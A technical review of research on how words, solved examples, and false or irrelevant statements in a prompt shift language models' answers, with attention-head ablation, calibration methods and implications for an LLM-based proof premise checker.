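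A random word in the prompt gains more on the correct answer in larger models, but they aren't more likely to answer with it. The word reduced the correct answer's logit lead by 2.2 in the largest Cerebras model and by 0.7 in the smallest, but the largest model started with a much bigger lead. The correct answer was still 8.2 ahead in the largest model, compared with 5.5 in the smallest. Larger models also did better on false claims, enough to change which answer came out ahead. After statements such as "The capital of Germany is Munich", the wrong answer's logit was on average 5.5 higher than the right one's in the smallest model, while the right answer's was 1.0 higher in the largest.

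Liu and Chu compared 20 models from four families, with up to 72 billion parameters. They tested factual questions and survey questions about values, and for the survey questions the context was an opinion on a different question. Entrainment fell as models got larger, from 3.91 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 3.35 in the largest. Distraction rose with size. In the Qwen3 family, an opinion in the prompt made a related opinion that was not in the prompt more likely, by 0.06 per token in the smallest model and 0.27 in the largest. Liu and Chu think that larger models pick up more of a context's topic and style and copy its exact words less.

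These results conflict less than they seem to. Both studies found that true statements of the same kind as the question cause less entrainment in larger models. Only Kukreja and colleagues tested random words, so the other study doesn't contradict their finding that larger models copy random words more. The rise in distraction also resembles a result in the Cerebras models, where related contexts raised the correct answer's logit by 1.35 in the smallest model and 3.34 in the largest, although the correct answer was not in the context.

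For false claims about the subject of the question, Kukreja and colleagues found much less entrainment in larger models, while Liu and Chu found slightly more. *Llama See, Llama Do* doesn't help settle this, because it uses "counterfactual" to mean a false claim about a different subject. The two conflicting studies measured different outputs, though. One measured whether "Munich" became more likely as the next word, and the other whether the model became more likely to repeat "Tokyo is part of France" in full. A larger model probably gives that false sentence a lower probability to start with, so the rise can be bigger even if the sentence ends up no more likely than in a small model. The next-word measure is more relevant to which answer the model gives.

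All of these models are much smaller than current frontier models, and the Cerebras and Pythia models are old. The trends might not continue.

### Finding the heads responsible

An attention head that attends to a word in the prompt does not necessarily cause an error involving that word. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied instructions that used "Do not" to forbid a word. Models paid more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not", but this was as true when they obeyed as when they failed. To find out what a head does, researchers switch it off and see what changes.

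Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so nobody can test every combination. Niu and colleagues instead used differentiable masking to search for a small set of heads whose removal put the correct answer furthest ahead of the distractor. They gave each head a switch that can set its output to zero. An on-off switch has no slope for an optimiser to follow, so the method gives each switch an adjustable probability and adds random noise. Each switch is fully on or off when the model runs, but the optimiser adjusts the probability as though the switch could move smoothly. A penalty for each head removed keeps the set small. The model's parameters do not change.

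The search found 36 heads for questions about capital cities (3.5% of the total) and between 30 and 110 for the other relations (about 3 to 11%). One test prompt stated that the capital of Germany is Moscow and then asked for the capital of Nigeria. "Berlin" and "Moscow" were the model's second and fourth choices. With the 36 heads turned off, they dropped to 53rd and 68th. "Berlin" was never in the prompt, so these heads affect more than the repetition of words. They also seem to be involved when the mention of Germany makes its real capital a more likely answer.

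Across the test questions about capitals, the distractor's average rank was 1,757 without a context, 38 with one, and 1,290 with a context but the heads turned off. The correct capital ranked first in all three conditions, so the distraction caused no errors, and turning off the heads had none to fix.

The set of heads is not unique. When Niu and colleagues repeated the search five times for capitals, each run returned between 60 and 96 heads. For any two runs, 32 to 55% of the heads found in at least one were found in both, compared with 3 to 5% expected by chance. Other heads may be able to perform the same function when the first ones are switched off.

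### One set of heads or many

Niu and colleagues argued that each relation has its own entrainment heads, but their results suggest that relations share some of them. Switching off the heads for capitals also reduced entrainment in every other relation they tested, though usually by less than switching off that relation's own heads did.

Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested this directly in the same model. They used 19 kinds of relation in four families, such as "a sparrow is a kind of bird" in the taxonomy family. Every distractor came from a true sentence: "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is ___". They measured the margin, which is the correct answer's logit minus the distractor's, and kept the 1,722 of 2,280 cases in which the sentence about the other subject lowered the margin by at least 0.5. The recovery score is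 the share of this loss that switching off the heads restores:

recovery = (margin with heads off − margin with heads on) / margin lost to the distractor

A score of 1 means full recovery. Heads found with one relation scored an average of 0.84 on relations from other families and 0.96 on other relations in the same family. They did best on the relation used to find them. If each relation had its own heads, the score across families would be close to zero.

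Zheng and Shi then ran the search on a mixture of all the relations. The 80 heads they found, 7.8% of the total, scored 1.46 on average. Sets of 80 heads found separately for each relation scored 1.40, and random sets scored slightly below zero. Of the 80 heads from the mixed search, 75 also appeared in at least one of the separate searches. The results for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B were similar. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from a shared group of heads, with smaller contributions from heads specific to a family or a relation.

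Scores above 1 also mean that switching off the heads does more than undo the distraction. In a gentler test on 100 cases, Zheng and Shi left the heads on but replaced their outputs just before the answer with those from the same question without a distractor. This recovered 60% of the lost margin, which is a more believable figure. Their prompts also repeat the wording of the question exactly, so some of the 80 heads may be induction heads.

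Liu and Chu also found a group of heads shared across relations. They ran a separate search for each of 16 relations and kept the heads that at least half of the searches selected, which were 2 to 4% of the total. Switching off these shared heads reduced average entrainment from 2.02 to 1.11. Switching off the full set found for each relation reduced it to 0.05.

### The side effects of switching heads off

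Niu and colleagues tested whether removing the 36 heads for capitals harmed the model's performance on other tasks. Accuracy on ten subjects from the MMLU exam fell from 56.3% to 55.5%, although virology fell by five points. Performance on spelling correction and translation from examples fell by at most about three points. On other factual relations, the correct answer was nearly always still among the top ten, but for some relations it ranked first less often. When the model had to name the country a landmark is in, first-place accuracy fell from 72% to 54.5%. Niu and colleagues consider first-place accuracy unreliable because several answers can be correct (apples may be red or green), but that doesn't explain the landmark result well.

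Shared heads seem safer to remove than relation-specific ones. In Zheng and Shi's test on questions without distractors, the correct answer was among the top three 82.9% of the time in the unaltered model, 84.1% with the shared heads off, and 72.3% with the heads for capitals off. But on a harder task, where the model had to learn arbitrary pairings from the prompt, turning off the shared heads reduced how often the correct answer was in the top ten from 67% to 61%.

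In Liu and Chu's tests, removing attention heads did little to restore accuracy. Removing the shared heads lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on average on questions without a context. When a true but irrelevant statement preceded the question, removing them raised accuracy from 60.7% to 64.5%, still well below the 77.5% measured without any statement. Removing each relation's own heads eliminated nearly all the measured entrainment but raised accuracy by only 1.4 points. Either the removal damaged something else, or most of the errors had another cause.

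### When the competing words are "true" and "false"

Entrainment makes a specific prediction about truth verdicts. The verdict depends on the difference between the logits of "true" and "false", so entrainment can shift it only by raising one of them more than the other:

context shift due to entrainment = (rise in the logit of "true") − (rise in the logit of "false")

As with the stray "Kiev", making a premise's content words more likely does not affect this difference. If the sentence "Old leaves fall in autumn" changes a model's verdict on the next premise, the model must be using the sentence in some way other than repeating its words.

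Prompts that ask for a truth verdict usually contain both "true" and "false" already. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) gives a standard prompt that prints the statement and then offers "(A) True (B) False". If appearing in the prompt boosts both words equally, neither gains an advantage. An extra "false" in the surrounding text could still make that verdict more likely, but the studies of entrainment don't show how much a second appearance adds, because they compare a word that is absent with one that is present.

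Suppose instead that the instruction mentions neither word, a model's isolated verdict is 0.95, and a stray "False" precedes the statement. If "false" gained 4.0, as random words did in Llama-3.1-8B, the verdict would fall to 0.26. But "false" is already a likely answer to such a question, and some likely distractors gained much less. In questions about the inside colour of a fruit, another fruit's colour started at 2% and gained only 1.2, which would lower the verdict to 0.85. In questions about continents, the distractors started at 0.9% and gained 3.7. These numbers are consistent with either a flipped verdict or a small change.

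No published study appears to have directly tested whether the word "true" or "false" in a prompt makes a model more likely to give that verdict. A simple experiment would put "true", "false" or a neutral word before the same statements and compare the log-odds of the verdicts.

In the nearest test, which used different labels, Ren and Wang (2026) in *Automatic or Controlled?* asked 15 models whether nouns were "living" or "nonliving", and repeated each noun four times with other nouns in between. By the fourth time, the log-odds of the correct label had risen by 5.0 to 6.9 in the seven base models. Since the other nouns were split almost evenly between the two labels, plain entrainment should have raised both labels about equally. More likely, the models were retrieving the label they had seen beside the same noun, or doing better because they had already seen the task answered. When Ren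 and Wang replaced the earlier labels with dots, the average rise in base models fell to 0.7. With the dots, repeating the noun lowered the log-odds of the correct label in seven of the eight instruct models.

Some evidence also suggests that two answer words printed in a prompt don't have equal effects. *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment* (2024) looked for attention heads that attend to the negative answer word in an instruction even when the right answer is "yes". According to *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), this work found that when an instruction contains both "Yes" and "No", models tend to attend more to "No", and that this goes with more negative answers. But attention alone doesn't prove that the printed word caused the answer.

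Frontier models differ in whether they favour "yes" or "no". Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten of them about moral dilemmas, varying the wording of the question and the order of the answer options. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without written reasoning had a bias of 0.70 towards "no" and 0.21 towards whichever answer came last. Claude Sonnet 5 favoured "yes". Both words were in every prompt, so their presence alone can't explain why the two models favoured different ones.

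The premises of a proof rarely contain the words "true" and "false". These words usually enter the prompt when a checker prints its earlier verdicts next to the premises, or shows the model some solved examples first.

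## How solved examples in the prompt shift true-or-false answers

Before asking a model to judge a statement, a checker often shows it a few solved examples, such as "Iron is a metal", marked true, and "Animals have six legs", marked false. Researchers call these few-shot examples and their answers labels. The examples can change the next verdict for good or bad reasons, depending on what the model takes from them.

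### What a model can take from an example

Models very readily copy the answer format of solved examples. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave three open models examples labelled "very positive" or "very negative". The probability that they would begin their own answer with "very" rose from under 0.1% to between 74 and 98%. A model that copies this format can still choose between "positive" and "negative" on the merits.

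Examples can also show what counts as true. If "Birds can fly" is labelled "true", then generalisations with exceptions count as true, which a one-line instruction rarely makes clear. When a model changes its verdict for this reason, it is answering a more precise question.

The share of "true" labels is at best weak evidence of whether the next statement is true, as with the four "false" examples before the statement about copper. Some labels may also be wrong, and the model then has to treat them either as mistakes or as a rule to follow, though the prompt doesn't indicate which.

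### Majority-label, recency and common-token bias

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, studied how the share and order of labels in a prompt's examples affect the answers of OpenAI's GPT-3. In one experiment, they gave a version with 2.7 billion parameters four labelled film reviews and had it classify new ones as positive or negative. Half of the new reviews were positive, so an unbiased classifier would give each answer about half the time.

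The model strongly favoured whichever label was more common in the examples, which is majority-label bias. But the order of the examples could outweigh the majority. After three positive reviews followed by one negative, the model answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time. It also strongly favoured "Negative" when the labels were balanced, with two positive reviews followed by two negative ones. Zhao and colleagues call this preference for the most recent labels recency bias. With some sets of four reviews, reordering alone could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. Swapping the reviews in a two-review prompt reduced accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

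Both biases also appeared in factual questions. On LAMA's fill-in-the-blank questions, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four example answers, when only 24.7% should have. The model overused the first example's answer by 8.5 percentage points and the last one's by 16.1. Contextual entrainment predicts this kind of repetition.

The third bias, common-token bias, is a preference for words that were frequent in the model's training text. On a test with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 answered "book" eleven times as often as "artist". The same bias could affect true-or-false answers if "true" and "false" were not equally common in the training text.

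Together, these biases often shift all the probabilities in one direction but mostly preserve their order. With one prompt, GPT-3 gave so many reviews a high probability of being positive that the usual cut-off of 0.5 produced many false positives. Raising the cut-off to 0.68 classified 94% of the reviews correctly, because the model had mostly given positive reviews higher probabilities than negative ones.

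### Contextual calibration

Finding the right cut-off normally takes labelled data. Zhao and colleagues proposed a way to estimate it without any, called contextual calibration. For truth verdicts, it works like this:

1. Keep the instruction and the examples exactly as they are, but replace the statement with a content-free input, such as "N/A".
2. Record the model's probabilities for "true" and "false", rescaled to sum to one. Zhao and colleagues averaged them over three inputs: "N/A", an empty string, and the marker that BERT uses for a blank.
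3. Put the real statement back and record its probabilities in the same way.
4. Divide each of these by the content-free probability of the same answer, and rescale the results to sum to one.

If p is the raw verdict and n the content-free one, the corrected probability is

q(true) = [p(true) / n(true)] / [p(true) / n(true) + p(false) / n(false)]

Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 0.7 and "false" 0.3 when the premise is "N/A", and 0.6 and 0.4 when the premise is real. Dividing the real premise's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.6 / 0.7 = 0.857 for "true" and 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.333 for "false". The corrected probability of "true" is then 0.857 / (0.857 + 1.333) = 0.39, so the verdict changes from "true" to "false".

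The method subtracts the log-odds of the content-free verdict from the log-odds of the raw one, giving 0.41 − 0.85 = −0.44. This is equivalent to raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7. The premise scored 0.6, less than the 0.7 the model assigned when given no premise.

The method often raised GPT-3's accuracy substantially. With four examples in the prompt, the largest version's accuracy at classifying news by topic rose from 61.0% to 85.9%. But the method did little for that version on RTE, where the model judges whether one passage implies another and guessing gets about half the answers right. Of the tests in the study, RTE most resembles checking a step in a proof.

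| Solved examples | GPT-3 2.7B, before → after calibration | GPT-3 175B, before → after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.8% → 49.5% | 57.8% → 57.8% |
| 1 | 49.6% → 50.4% | 62.9% → 62.8% |
| 4 | 44.0% → 54.5% | 58.7% → 60.4% |
| 8 | 49.2% → 54.8% | 66.2% → 65.5% |

Calibration raised the small model's accuracy from slightly below chance to slightly above it. Calibration can remove a model's bias towards one answer, but it doesn't enable the model to tell good inferences from bad ones.

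### When the correction fails

The method assumes that a model's verdict on "N/A" is pure bias. That is doubtful in a truth task, because "N/A" isn't a true statement and a capable model might sensibly lean towards "false". Suppose the model gives "true" a probability of 0.2 for "N/A" for that reason, and 0.3 for a dubious premise. Calibration would raise the premise's probability to 0.63, so it would be classified as true. The choice of placeholder also affects the result. In Zhao and colleagues' test on film reviews, calibrating with the word "the" raised accuracy from 66.5% to 69.1%, while "the man." raised it to 79.4%.

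A single correction also can't fix a bias that varies from one statement to the next. Liu tested calibration on prompts whose examples all had the same label. Calibration repaired the answers on an arithmetic task, but on a task of telling dogs from cats, accuracy stayed 40 points lower than with balanced examples.

The method also works less well on newer models. In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) tested ten open models, half of them base models and half instruction-tuned, on 279 classification and multiple-choice tasks. Contextual calibration brought little or no gain in accuracy, and it made the instruction-tuned models substantially more biased. Reif and Schwartz suggest that instruction tuning rarely includes inputs like "N/A", so a model's response to one is a poor guide to how it treats real questions.

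Their alternative estimates the bias from the solved examples themselves. It removes each example from the prompt in turn and asks the model to judge it using the others. It then averages the probabilities within each label and then across labels, so that an uneven mix doesn't distort the estimate, and uses the result in place of the "N/A" verdict. With 8 or 16 examples, this leave-one-out method beat the other calibration methods on both accuracy and bias. It needs both true and false examples, so it doesn't work when all the examples are true.

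Reif and Schwartz also measured the problem differently, because average accuracy can hide a strong bias toward one answer. They calculated a model's accuracy for each answer separately, then divided the standard deviation of those accuracies by overall accuracy. With eight examples in the prompt, the result was still around 0.4. On a true-or-false task with 70% overall accuracy, a model with that score would get 98% of the true statements right but only 42% of the false ones. The leave-one-out method lowered the score but left a considerable bias.

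Some systems choose new examples for every question. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that the bias then changes with every prompt, so estimating it separately for each question can take a great deal of computation. Reusing one estimate takes less computation but misses those changes.

### False labels and the layer where accuracy falls

The effects described so far come from correctly labeled examples in unfortunate proportions or orders. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied examples with wrong labels. They gave models up to 40 solved examples from 14 classification datasets and swapped the labels by a fixed rule, so that every example of a given class had the same wrong label. They kept the labels balanced on average and scored the answers with a form of calibration, which makes majority-label bias an unlikely explanation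 for the results.

With 40 examples in the prompt, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 points less accurate after false labels than after correct ones. On tasks with more than two answers, it increasingly gave the specific wrong answer that fit the rule behind the false labels, so its errors weren't just random.

Halawi and colleagues then looked at where in the model this happened. Normally, only the last layer's output is converted into a prediction. They used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the same conversion to the output of earlier layers, to see what the model would have answered had it stopped there.

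In the early layers, accuracy was similar whether the examples had correct or false labels. The two accuracies then diverged sharply at what Halawi and colleagues call a critical layer, which in GPT-J was between layers 13 and 14 of 28 for nearly all datasets. After that point, accuracy tended to rise with correct labels and fall with false ones. When the researchers removed every layer after layer 16, GPT-J's average accuracy rose from 37.4% to 47.7% with false labels and fell only from 65.5% to 64.0% with correct ones.

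They call this overthinking, since the later layers made the answer worse. They found it in all 11 models they tested, including three instruction-tuned ones, but the size of the effect varied a lot. The same cut gained 2.7 points in GPT2-XL and only 0.9 in GPT-NeoX, a larger model.

Switching off just the attention heads in GPT-J's late layers helped as much as removing those layers entirely. Halawi and colleagues therefore looked for what they call false induction heads, which have three properties:

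- They attend to the labels of earlier examples.
- They attend mainly to examples of the same class as the new item.
- They make the labels they attend to more likely.

In a toy task where vegetables were labeled "sport", when the input was "beet", such a head attended to the labels after "tomato" and "garlic" and promoted "sport". These heads match items by category, whereas an ordinary induction head needs a repeated word.

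Switching off the five heads in GPT-J that best fitted the first two properties closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap on average, which would be about 11 points of a 28-point gap. It barely reduced accuracy after correct examples. Switching off five random heads had almost no effect. Although the heads were identified using only the toy task, removing them helped on most of the real datasets, so their role seems fairly general. When only half the labels were false, removing them closed just 15% of the gap.

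### Why removing these heads could do harm

The same mechanism can also be useful. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave models sums whose answers were always one too high, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", and then asked for "3+3". All six models learned to add the extra one, and the best two were almost perfect after eight examples. In Gemma-2-9B, earlier layers worked out the ordinary sum and late layers added the extra one.

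After 16 solved sums whose answers were each one too high, the model followed this "add one" rule 86% of the time. Six attention heads were responsible for most of this behavior. When Ye and colleagues replaced those heads' outputs with the ones from a prompt of ordinary sums, the model went back to correct arithmetic every time.

But the same six heads also helped with a letter-shifting cipher and with addition in base 8. The sum "13+35=50" is wrong in ordinary arithmetic but right in base 8, which uses only the digits 0 to 7. The sum alone doesn't show whether it is an error or follows a different convention. Ye and colleagues warn that removing heads like these to make a model more truthful could damage useful abilities.

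The model had little ability in base 8 to begin with. When the ordinary answer needed changing, the model changed it correctly only about 15% of the time, and never with its rule-copying heads disabled. The more serious problem for a truth checker is that examples can legitimately set a standard for "true", and a model without those heads might ignore that standard along with the mistakes in the examples.

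### Whether correct labels matter

Halawi and colleagues' results seem to contradict a well-known claim by Sewon Min and colleagues, who reported in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) that giving examples random labels barely reduced accuracy. This suggested that models learn the format from examples and largely ignore which answer goes with which input. Kang Min Yoo and colleagues replied the same year in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, and Jannik Kossen and colleagues later also found that this pairing matters under some conditions. Even in Min and colleagues' results, wrong labels had a large effect on GPT-J.

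Part of the disagreement comes from treating random and reversed labels as the same test. In a two-answer task, random labels are right half the time and suggest no consistent rule, while reversed labels are always wrong and suggest a clear one. When Halawi and colleagues tried both on GPT-J, random labels lowered accuracy by 15 points and systematically false labels lowered it by 28.

More recent models still respond to reversed labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models on eight datasets, swapping the labels or, where there were more than two, rotating them. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

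| Task | No examples | Eight correct examples | Eight false examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this film review positive? (SST-2) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| Does one sentence imply another? (MNLI) | 60.9% | 77.6% | 58.9% |
| Do two questions ask the same thing? (QQP) | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% |
| Average of all eight datasets | 69.5% | 79.3% | 52.8% |

The question-pair results support Min and colleagues. False examples raised accuracy by 31 points and correct ones by 38, so the model must have been learning mainly from something other than correct labels. The film-review results support their critics. The model classified the reviews well without examples, and eight false examples lowered its accuracy to about chance. A single false example lowered accuracy by only 5 to 10 points on such tasks, so a study with few examples could easily find little harm.

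So an occasional labelling mistake is probably a small risk for a checker, but a consistent one, such as marking every generalisation that has exceptions as false, could act as an instruction to the model.

### How far the biases persist in newer models

The evidence on label proportions in newer models is mixed. Reif and Schwartz gave Llama-2 and Mistral models eight examples per prompt on 197 two-answer tasks and varied how many examples had each label. Bias barely increased until seven or all eight examples shared a label, and instruction-tuned models were less sensitive than the others. But these results average over many tasks and over skews in both directions, so a strong effect in one direction on some tasks could go unnoticed.

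Liu tested the extreme case, in which all eight examples had the same label. Six base models released between 2023 and 2026, with up to 8 billion parameters, got at most 12% of the items with the other label right, compared with 51 to 86% after balanced examples. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 42% when seven of the eight labels agreed and zero when all eight did. A logit-lens test on Llama-3.2-1B resembled Halawi and colleagues' findings, in that the right answer was ahead almost every time in the middle layers but the later layers overrode it.

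This may not be a mistake. Eight identical answers are reasonable evidence that the task is to give that answer every time, especially for a base model with no instruction to the contrary. Liu argues against that reading with examples labelled with assorted nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex", which suggest no sensible task. The models still put 42 to 67% of their probability on those words and under 0.2% on the correct answer.

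The prompt's format also matters. Two instruction-tuned models showed gaps of 52 to 87 points when Liu gave them the examples as plain text. In the chat format they were trained for, the gap shrank to 18 points in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the pattern reversed in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Results from plain-text prompts may therefore exaggerate the problem in ordinary chat use.

Solved examples also sway larger commercial models to some extent. *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student--AI Dialogues* (2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash sort students by learning style, and the examples often strengthened or reversed the models' existing preferences. With examples, GPT-4o recognised 112 of 114 students in one category and none of the 39 in its opposite. A learning style is much harder to establish than a simple fact, so the models may have had little besides the examples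 to rely on.

*Quantifying LLM Biases Across Instruction Boundary in Mixed Question Forms* (2025) tested models with "True", "False" and "Unknown" as the possible answers. Removing the "Unknown" example made models answer "Unknown" more often and raised accuracy slightly. The increase in "Unknown" answers is not what we would expect if models copied labels from the examples.

The test closest to a premise checker comes from Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*. They used Llama-3.1-8B as a judge that compares an answer about a video with a reference answer and says whether to accept it. They changed the four solved examples but kept the judged answers the same. Two people also judged 200 answers from each of two datasets, and another model settled their disagreements. On the first dataset, this process accepted 113 answers and rejected 87.

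| Labels in the four examples | Answers the judge accepted | Bad answers caught, of 87 | Good answers rejected, of 113 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 yes, 3 no | 58.0% | 54 | 30 |
| 2 yes, 2 no (first set) | 55.5% | 47 | 42 |
| 2 yes, 2 no (second set) | 55.0% | 54 | 36 |
| 3 yes, 1 no | 86.0% | 21 | 7 |

Mostly "yes" examples made the judge far more lenient, but mostly "no" examples didn't make it stricter. The second dataset showed the same pattern. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge is already biased towards "yes", so "no" examples must first overcome that bias. But with balanced examples, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than the human-based standard did, which doesn't fit that explanation well, and they didn't record the probabilities needed to test it.

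The result also depends on a single set of mostly "yes" examples, which had a different mix of question types from the other sets. The direction at least held in a separate test with only one example, where acceptance was 5 to 7 points higher when the label was "yes" than when it was "no". Other models might show the opposite asymmetry, since Huang found that some frontier models favour "no".

Krishna Kumar, Liu, and Ahmad and colleagues all tested models with at most 12 billion parameters and had them answer without writing out any reasoning. Their results are good evidence that the old biases persist in small current models, but weak evidence about frontier models that reason before answering.

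### A premise checker with mostly true examples

A premise checker can easily end up with mostly "true" examples. Examples taken from finished proofs will include few false premises, because a good proof has none. Ahmad and colleagues make a similar point about judges, whose designers tend to pick good answers as examples.

Suppose a checker examines a proof's four premises separately and passes the proof only if it accepts all four. Suppose also that it has the same error rates as their judge on the first dataset, and that its errors are independent.

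| Examples shown to the checker | Sound proof passes | Proof with one false premise passes |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced (second set) | 22% | 12% |
| Three-quarters "yes" | 77% | 63% |

When most of the solved examples in the prompt have the answer "yes", the model accepts five times as many faulty proofs as it does with balanced examples. It also accepts many sound proofs that it would otherwise reject, so someone who tested it only on sound proofs would conclude that it had improved. But its acceptance is now weaker evidence that a proof is sound. The model is 1.8 times as likely to accept a sound proof as a faulty one with balanced examples, and only 1.2 times as likely with mostly "yes" examples.

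Balancing the true and false labels is the obvious remedy, and the false examples should be plausible enough to resemble the errors a model really makes. Liu suggests ending with a correctly labelled example of the less common kind, because one such example completely reversed the effect of seven others when it came last but had no effect when it came first. This advice is risky, since Zhao and colleagues found that a single negative review in last place made GPT-3 call nearly everything negative. Averaging verdicts over several orders and several sets of examples is safer, and Ahmad and colleagues recommend at least four sets.

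Solved examples can also distort the comparison between a premise judged alone and the same premise judged inside its proof. If only one of the two prompts contains examples, their bias becomes part of the measured context shift. Putting the same examples in both prompts' instructions largely removes the problem. A bias that adds 0.8 to the log-odds of "true" in both prompts cancels when one log-odds value is subtracted from the other, although each verdict still leans too far toward "true". The cancellation won't be exact if recency matters, because in the longer prompt the rest of the proof separates the last example from the premise.

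## Misleading and irrelevant statements earlier in a prompt or conversation

A full sentence from a user, a document or another program is often about the particular statement a model has to judge, whereas a stray word or a solved example rarely is. If that sentence contradicts what the model learned in training, researchers call this a knowledge conflict. The standard test puts a falsehood directly before a question about it: "The capital of France is London. What is the capital of France?"

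Earlier statements can mislead a model by openly contradicting the correct answer, by taking a falsehood for granted, or by being true but suggesting the wrong answer. In a long conversation, much of the earlier text may also be irrelevant to the question.

### Scoring context against stored knowledge

In *Context versus prior knowledge in language models* (2024), Kevin Du and colleagues proposed two scores for the influence of context on a model's answers. The persuasion score measures how much one context changes the model's answers to a question. The susceptibility score averages persuasion over many contexts, so it measures how easily context in general changes the answers to that question.

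persuasion(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) · log₂ [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)]

susceptibility(q) = Σ_c p(c) · persuasion(c, q)

The first sum runs over the possible answers *a*, and p(a | q) is the probability of an answer averaged over all the contexts. Suppose a checker asks whether copper conducts electricity after one of four equally likely sentences. Three are unrelated to copper and leave "true" at 0.96, and the fourth denies the claim and lowers it to 0.40. The average is 0.82, so the denial's persuasion score is

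0.40 · log₂(0.40 / 0.82) + 0.60 · log₂(0.60 / 0.18) = 0.63 bits

Each unrelated sentence scores 0.13 bits, and the question's susceptibility is (3 × 0.13 + 0.63) / 4, or about 0.26 bits. The maximum for a question with two answers is 1 bit.

Unlike the context shift, persuasion is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a sentence pushed the verdict towards "true" or "false". Its baseline is also an average over contexts, not the isolated verdict. The denial pulled that average down, so the unrelated sentences score above zero here. The context shift is more useful for checking one premise in one proof, while susceptibility can show which statements are easy to sway in general. Du and colleagues studied how the outcome depends on a subject's prominence in the training text and on how confidently the context makes its claim.

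*How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025) gives a model one piece of misinformation and measures how often it keeps the answer it learned in training (the "memorization ratio"). It separately measures how often the model recognises misinformation as false.

### The wordings that persuade most

Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested whether models accept a false claim more or less often when it is phrased as a flat statement, a rumour or a command, among other forms. They took 3,462 facts with a single right answer, paired each with a wrong answer of the same kind, and phrased the resulting false claim in 19 ways.

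After each false claim, the model answered two yes-or-no questions, such as "Is Paris the capital of France?" and "Is London the capital of France?" It counted as following the context only if it answered "no" and then "yes", and as following its memory only if it answered "yes" and then "no". The context-following rate leaves out contradictory pairs of answers, so a model that follows the context on 30 facts, follows its memory on 50 and contradicts itself on 20 has a rate of 30 / 80, or 37.5%.

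They tested 18 open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and for each one they used only facts that it judged correctly in isolation. Every case of context-following was therefore a pair of flipped verdicts. Two models knew too few of the facts, which left 16. These wordings ranked consistently above or below the rest:

| Wording | Example | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Command | "Remember that London is the capital of France." | High |
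| Appeal to authority | "According to the World Factbook, the capital of France is London." | High |
| Emotional appeal | "Just accept the truth that London is the capital of France!" | High |
| Formal language | "The sovereign capital of the French Republic is London." | High |
| Talking as if to a child | "Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London." | High |
| Supposition | "Suppose London is the capital of France." | High |
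| Hedge | "The capital of France might be London." | Low |
| Someone else's belief | "My brother believes the capital of France is London." | Low |
| Counterfactual | "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France." | Low |
| Rhetorical question | "Isn't London the capital of France?" | Low |

The evidence is strongest for commands, emotional appeals, appeals to authority and hedges, because they also stood out in the results that Du and colleagues published at the Association for Computational Linguistics conference in July 2026. The test compared ranks, so it shows which wordings were consistently more persuasive, but not by how much.

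Some of these differences are reasonable. A reference work deserves more trust than someone's brother, and "might be" commits the speaker to little. A model that answers "yes" after "Suppose London is the capital of France" may be following the instruction to accept the premise. The effects of commands and emotional appeals are harder to defend, since these add force to a claim but no evidence.

Larger Llama and Gemma models followed false claims less often than smaller ones, but the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models followed them often at every size. Instruction tuning usually made models more resistant, though the tuned version of Qwen3-8B followed false claims about 18 points more often than the base version.

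### Falsehoods taken for granted

One of the 19 wordings presupposes the false claim instead of stating it, as in "Did the Queen cheer because London is the capital of France?" A person can answer "no" to that question without challenging the claim about London. Du and colleagues found that this wording was neither significantly more nor less persuasive than the others.

A false presupposition can be difficult to spot without specific knowledge because the question containing it can sound ordinary. One example is "How old was the Iranian who won the 125-kilogram freestyle wrestling gold in Rio?" No Iranian won that event in 2016, so any age the model gives will be wrong. Iran's freestyle gold went to Hassan Yazdani at 74 kilograms.

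Presuppositions also limit isolated checks, because removing the text around a premise doesn't remove an assumption inside it. A yes-or-no verdict on "The capital of France, London, lies on a river" has to cover two claims, one false and one true. The checker should split such a premise into separate claims before asking about them.

A report of a belief can be true even when the belief is false, as with "I believe the Moon is a star." Earlier research suggested that capable models often failed to acknowledge a user's belief when it was false. *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* extended the test to nine models and 18 ways of expressing belief, and found that the failure shrank or disappeared with some phrasings. A checker given "Ptolemy thought the Sun circled the Earth" should make clear whether its verdict is about what Ptolemy believed or how the Sun moves.

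### False medical claims

Medical questions are a harder test than questions about capital cities, because the false claims sound plausible and models have more reason to doubt their own answers. In *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write a false claim supporting each wrong option in 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions, then added one of these claims to each question. Average accuracy across 11 model configurations fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. Of the answers that had been right without the claim, 51.5% became wrong, and most of these switched to the option the claim supported.

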